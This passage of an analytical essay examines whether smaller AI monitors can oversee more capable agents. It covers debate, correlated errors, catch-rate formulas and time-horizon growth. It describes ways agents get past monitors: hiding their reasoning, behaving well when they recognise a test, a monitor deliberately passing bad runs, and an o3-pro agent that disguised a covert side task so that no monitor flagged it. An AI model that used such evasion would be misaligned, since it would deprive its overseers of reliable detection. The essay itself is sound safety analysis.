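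A small human study raises a similar concern. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems, and were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference could be chance, since there were only about 150 judgements in each condition, but there was no sign that the explanations helped. Explanations did help language models that had to judge without reasoning first, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. A weak monitor may therefore judge much more accurately overall when given explanations, but still be more easily misled when the answer is wrong.

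Better presentation did not fix the problem. Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations from the three small models as numbered steps, in more formal prose or in simpler language. On school arithmetic, all three kinds of rewrite lowered verifiability. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers the model was least confident about also did little to help, because a model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is wrong.

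Methods that added new information worked better. In mathematics, a method called reflect-and-rephrase compares a solution with several alternatives and rewrites the explanation to point out where they disagree. This raised verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083 but did not consistently help on factual questions. On those, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086. That requires a fact-checker more capable than the model being examined, which a developer with a small monitor lacks.

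### Debate

Another capable model could also point out the flaw in a persuasive explanation. This is the idea behind *debate*, which AI safety researchers proposed in 2018 and Engels and colleagues used for one of their games. The judge, a weaker model or a person, only has to recognise the flaw when the opposing debater explains it.

The best-known evidence in favour is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). Its debaters had read a long text that the judges couldn't see. After a debate, language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, presumably because it helped the honest side more. This contrasts with the findings of Zhu and colleagues, whose raters heard only one side.

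*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) covered more kinds of task and had more mixed results. Debate was consistently better than having one model argue for an answer that might be wrong. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't, but it did not consistently do so when the judge and debaters had the same information.

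That is discouraging for a small monitor, which can often read the same transcript as a larger model but is less able to understand it. Stronger debaters made the judges only modestly more accurate. This roughly agrees with the later Debate game of Engels and colleagues, where the judge's ability mattered more than that of the model arguing for the wrong answer.

Like debate, Zhu and colleagues' reflect-and-rephrase method uses disagreement to show a reader where to look. Its uneven results suggest a limit that debate may share. A reader can rework the step where two mathematical solutions diverge, but may have no way to tell which of two explanations is right when they disagree about a fact.

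Debate also depends on at least one participant noticing the mistake. If both debaters and the judge believe the same falsehood, nobody will challenge it.

### Mistakes that models share

If a monitor and the model it checks tend to make the same mistakes, the monitor will catch fewer of them than its own accuracy suggests. In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the measure of this tendency is how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would lead one to expect:

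similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would still give the same answer about 81% of the time, mostly because both were right. If they actually agree 87% of the time, their similarity is (0.87 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.3. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers.)

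Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks they used, models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). For all nine judges, similarity to the judge still predicted higher marks after they controlled for the models' real accuracy.

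In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

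Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking other models' answers. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, because the judge accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A small monitor that only compares answers could therefore raise many false alarms about a stronger model. Zhou and colleagues' monitors could read worked solutions, and they accepted nearly all the correct solutions from the strongest models.

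Shared mistakes can make a more accurate monitor less useful. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows when. If one model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims, another accepts a share p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share that both accept is

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. Dividing the total by p₁ gives the share of the first model's mistakes that the second model misses. The table shows this share for a monitored model that wrongly accepts 5% of false claims.

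| Monitor's own error rate | Correlation with the monitored model's errors | Monitored model's mistakes that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 36% |
| 6% | 0.2 | 27% |
| 6% | 0.5 | 58% |

A monitor with a 6% error rate is better than one with a 10% error rate if their errors are equally correlated with those of the model they check. But if the correlation is 0.5 for the more accurate monitor and 0.2 for the less accurate one, the more accurate monitor misses 58% of the model's mistakes and the less accurate one misses 36%. Narrowing the capability gap between monitor and model can therefore lower the catch rate if their mistakes become similar enough.

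Accuracy seems to matter more in practice than this example might suggest. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. They read each model's verdict both from its answer and from probes of its internal signals, and adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when using their answers, compared with 9.1% when using one kind of probe. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors, so the improvement came from greater accuracy.

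Even so, comparing two models' answers revealed only a minority of mistakes. With probes, the less accurate model disagreed with roughly 40% of the other's errors and made the same mistakes in the remaining cases.

Choosing a monitor from a different model family made little difference. With one kind of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model. The question isn't settled, because Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Lu and others that found cross-family checks particularly effective. Gorbett and colleagues had their models judge fixed claims instead of each other's work. They expect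 that mistakes may overlap more when models judge each other's work.

A developer can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, because one of the claims is false. With the same adjustment to the answers, this test detected 30% to 78% of the shared mistakes, depending on the dataset. It can't detect a mistake when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A monitor trained to avoid contradicting itself will mostly make mistakes of this kind.

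Adding more monitors doesn't solve the problem either, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among monitors like these would often overrule the one that caught the error.

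## When the gap would become dangerous

A capability gap isn't dangerous in itself. A monitor that misses a tenth of bad runs may be good enough for an agent that tidies spreadsheets and far too weak for one that can change the software of a power station. Suppose an agent carries out N runs a month, a share p of them contain a harmful act, the monitor has a catch rate of c, and each missed act does harm worth H. The gap is dangerous when

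N · p · (1 − c) · H > T

where T is the most expected harm per month that the developer can tolerate. Rearranging gives the catch rate the monitor needs:

c ≥ 1 − T / (N · p · H)

A hypothetical developer's agents do a million runs a month, and one run in 100,000 involves a harmful act. The developer's monitor catches 90% of these acts. Each one it misses costs $50,000, and the developer can tolerate $100,000 of expected harm a month.

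| Situation | Harmful acts a month | Harm per missed act | Expected harm at a 90% catch rate | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 80% |
| Ten times as many runs | 100 | $50,000 | $500,000 | 98% |
| Ten times the harm per act as well | 100 | $500,000 | $5 million | 99.8% |

At the start, the monitor is better than it needs to be. By the last row, it must miss no more than one act in 500, even though neither the monitor nor the agent has changed.

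More runs also make a high catch rate harder to reach. If staff can review only a fixed number of flagged runs, a developer whose traffic grows tenfold must set a stricter threshold for flagging, which lowers the catch rate.

Expected harm is a poor guide when the harm is irreversible. A developer might then limit the chance that even one harmful act gets past the monitor. If the monitor's misses are independent, that chance is 1 − cⁿ, where c is the catch rate and n is the number of attempts. With ten attempts, a 99% catch rate gives a 9.6% chance, and getting below 1% requires a catch rate of about 99.9%. Real misses probably aren't independent, since a trick that works once is likely to work again. For the same catch rate, this makes it less likely that at least one attempt succeeds, but more likely that many do if one does.

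A developer that shuts an agent down after the first confirmed catch can manage with a weaker monitor. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful acts and its misses are independent, an average of 0.11 harmful acts get through before the first catch. This protects well against sabotage that takes many separate steps, but not against a single disastrous act.

### A monitor that stays the same number of months behind

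The gap can widen even if the monitor never falls further behind in time. Suppose the frontier's time horizon doubles every d months and the monitor is as capable as the frontier was m months ago. The frontier has had m/d doublings since then, so

agent's time horizon / monitor's time horizon = 2^(m/d)

If progress becomes twice as fast, d halves and the ratio becomes 2^(2m/d), the square of what it was.

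Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page updated in October 2026, gives METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158). The table shows the ratio at that pace, half that pace and twice that pace.

| Monitor's lag | Doubling every 258 days | Every 129 days | Every 64.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 8 months | 1.9 | 3.7 | 14 |
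| 12 months | 2.7 | 7.1 | 51 |

Faster progress has this effect only if the monitor's lag is fixed in calendar time, as when a developer tests each model for eight months before trusting it as a monitor. The effect doesn't apply to a new monitor trained alongside the agent with a tenth of the compute. That monitor's time horizon is shorter than the agent's by a factor of roughly 2.8 to 4.2 however fast the frontier moves, so if progress doubles in speed, its lag falls from about eight months to about four. The developer with the eight-month testing period would have to halve it to get the same result.

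A slowdown would narrow the gap. Whitfill and colleagues argue that time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so if compute grew at half the rate, time horizons would take twice as long to double, which would reduce a 3.7-fold gap to 1.9-fold. Using OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that models will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. But their model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments and not on research labour, whether human or AI. The forecast fails if AI researchers can speed up progress without more compute.

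The warning sign is a rising ratio of the newest agent's time horizon to that of the monitor in use. This ratio may be hard to measure, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its older set of tasks. Cheating also distorts results on long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. If agents cheat more than monitors do, the measured ratio overstates the gap. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

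### Whether progress is speeding up

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

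Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ho and colleagues found that a scale of this kind predicts the logarithm of time horizon well, so doubling the growth rate of the scores should roughly halve the time horizon's doubling time.

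The estimate is less firm than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The drop may mean Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. At 1.4 times the old pace, an agent's time horizon would be 6.2 times as long as that of a monitor eight months behind, compared with 12 times as long at 1.9 times the old pace. Outsiders also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

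Whether progress will keep speeding up depends partly on what is causing the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. This is evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' assumption about labour, at least at one company.

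Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping with research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If both used to contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power is unchanged, output rises only with the square root of the work, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the work.

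Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Such reports can be badly wrong. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. But the tenfold estimate comes from measured progress, so it doesn't rely on what staff believe.

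If faster progress produces better AI researchers, which speed progress up again, the doubling time could keep falling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Progress could accelerate even with diminishing returns to training compute, because a developer can get more from each unit of compute by finding better algorithms.

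In contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some parts of the process, but humans remained involved.

Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less restrained in an interview with the *Financial Times* published on 29 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called AI systems that help improve their successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, though he did not say that the process runs without people. The two statements can both be true, because AI could contribute a lot to a model without yet making overall progress faster than before. Four Gemini 4 models appeared in five weeks, but they offer different tradeoffs between speed and depth, so their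 release dates are weak evidence of how fast the frontier is moving.

Benchmark trends also may not describe real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work shortens the agent's and the monitor's time horizons by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change. The growth rate matters more for monitoring, because slower growth means a smaller ratio for the same lag. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

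The evidence favours some acceleration at Anthropic, but is too weak to show that the whole field is moving twice as fast. According to Mowshowitz, including unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and made it easier to distinguish a steady speed-up from a single jump. A developer can't settle the question from published models alone, so it has to compare its monitor with the strongest agents it runs internally.

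It may also recognise the change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That delay of nearly four months is almost one doubling of time horizon at the older pace and almost two at twice that pace.

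### When only weaker models can be trusted

A developer could avoid a fixed lag by approving new monitors faster. But if it trusts a model only because the model isn't capable enough to scheme, faster approval doesn't help. Its best monitor is just below the capability level where scheming becomes possible, and that level doesn't rise as frontier models improve.

Suppose the agent's time horizon is 3.7 times that of the best trusted monitor today. If the frontier time horizon doubles every 129 days and the monitor can't improve, the agent's horizon will be 26 times the monitor's after one year and 187 times after two. If the frontier advances twice as fast, the ratio will reach 187 in one year. Cheaper compute doesn't help, because the developer could already afford a better monitor but has decided not to trust one.

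Progress in small models makes this worse in one way. If a model trained with 10^25 operations is just below the limit today, then at the pace of algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a model trained with about 8 × 10^23 operations will reach the same level in two years. Trusted monitors will take less compute to train, but a developer can no longer assume that a model is trustworthy because it is small.

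The limit may differ by use. A monitor that reads one transcript, returns a number and keeps no memory has fewer ways to do harm than an agent with access to a company's servers, so a developer might trust a model as a monitor before trusting it as an agent. But the monitor could still deliberately pass bad runs, which requires no such access. Recognising a subtle plan also takes similar skills to making one. In METR's test of hidden side tasks, models with longer time horizons were better both at catching other models and at avoiding detection.

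A developer would have early warning of this problem if the ratio rose with each new agent while the approved monitor stayed the same. The developer could also give a candidate monitor a hidden side task and test whether other monitors catch it. Once the candidate regularly evades them, the developer can no longer base its trust on the candidate being unable to hide things.

Supporters of larger monitors can reply that inability is only one basis for trust. If tests could show that a capable model isn't working against its developer, the limit would rise as the tests improved. Developers already argue this way. In a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by these models was "very low but not negligible", and that this conclusion also covered future models within a specified scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*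 (2025) examined the argument from outside the company. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

These reviews show that outsiders can examine such a case, but they don't establish that a model would monitor honestly. A finding that sabotage is unlikely in ordinary use doesn't settle whether the model would report misbehaviour by a copy of itself or its successor. The finding may also rest partly on safeguards that include monitoring, in which case using it to justify the choice of monitor would be circular.

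A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR was concerned that this could weaken the assessment of Opus 4.6 and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. The problem is likely to get worse as models become more capable, since a better model should be better at telling a test from real work. Testing has probably raised the limit somewhat, but there is no good evidence yet that the limit can rise as fast as frontier models improve.

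### Hidden reasoning and work without clear answers

A monitor's catch rate can fall below the level it needs even if neither model's ability changes. If models stop writing down their plans, as GPT-6 Astra's results suggest they may, the monitor loses some of its best evidence. In METR's test, hiding GPT-5's reasoning raised the average miss rate from 20% to 48%. By the formula for expected harm, that increase is as bad as 2.4 times as many harmful acts. The warning sign is a monitor that does no better with the agent's reasoning than without it. This could also happen because the agent's actions have become easier to read, so the developer should check that the catch rate without reasoning hasn't gone up.

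Work that is hard to check causes a different problem, because the developer may not know what its monitor misses. An agent can choose a bad research direction through bad luck, poor judgement or sabotage, and the developer may not learn the outcome for months. Even in programming, automatic tests are an incomplete check. When METR ran an agent on some real software tasks in 2025, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

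Recent progress has been uneven in a way that could hurt monitors. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models were weaker at tasks needing judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so agents' coding skill may grow faster than a monitor's ability to judge whether a user would have approved of an action, even if the monitor is as new and as large as the agent.

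A developer can partly correct this by training monitors on runs where testers planted the misbehaviour, since those have known answers. Growing disagreement among human reviewers about whether flagged runs are bad is a useful sign of the limit, because the developer then no longer has reliable labels for measuring a catch rate.

### What a developer could measure first

Before relying on a smaller monitor, a developer could calculate the catch rate the monitor needs. The developer knows roughly how many runs its agents carry out and can estimate the damage they could do with their access. The share of runs that are harmful is harder to know, because the developer learns about harmful runs mostly from the monitor. If the monitor catches 90% of planted cases and finds nine real ones in a month, about ten probably occurred. But if the planted cases are easier to spot than real ones, the true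 number is higher, and so is the catch rate the monitor needs.

The developer then needs enough planted cases to test the requirement. If a monitor catches all n of them, the developer can be 95% confident that the monitor's miss rate on cases of that kind is below about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 20% takes about 15 cases, while 2% takes 150 and 0.2% takes 1,500. If the monitor misses even one, the developer needs more cases to show the same rate. Staff should be able to handle the false positives at the expected volume of real traffic. The runs should also come from the strongest internal agent, ideally after it has practiced hiding things.

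Running a larger monitor on the same transcripts would show how much detection is lost by using a smaller one. If the larger monitor catches many cases that the smaller one misses, size is part of the problem, but if both miss the same cases, a bigger monitor won't help much. In one of METR's runs, an agent based on OpenAI's o3-pro had to secretly copy a certain phrase into a file. Its main task was to get a password out of another model, so it tried the phrase as a guess and then recorded it in the file as a "candidate passphrase". Every monitor gave the run a low suspicion score. A developer that found such cases would do better to give the monitor more evidence or restrict what the agent can do than to use a larger monitor.

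One test also can't show how long a monitor will remain good enough. To estimate this, a developer could run the same monitor against several agents of increasing ability and plot the miss rate against the ratio of time horizons. METR's monitoring work has the similar goal of finding scaling laws for the effectiveness of automated monitors (METR, 2025).

Suppose the monitor misses 5% of harmful acts when the agent's time horizon is four times as long as its own, and 10% when it is eight times as long. If the miss rate keeps doubling with the ratio, it reaches 20% at a ratio of 16. A developer that needs to catch 80% of harmful acts and starts at a ratio of four could keep the same monitor while the frontier time horizon doubles twice. This would take about eight and a half months if the horizon doubles every 129 days, and a little over four months if it doubles twice as fast. If the developer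 also doubles the number of runs, it can tolerate a miss rate of only 10% and has to replace the monitor after one doubling.
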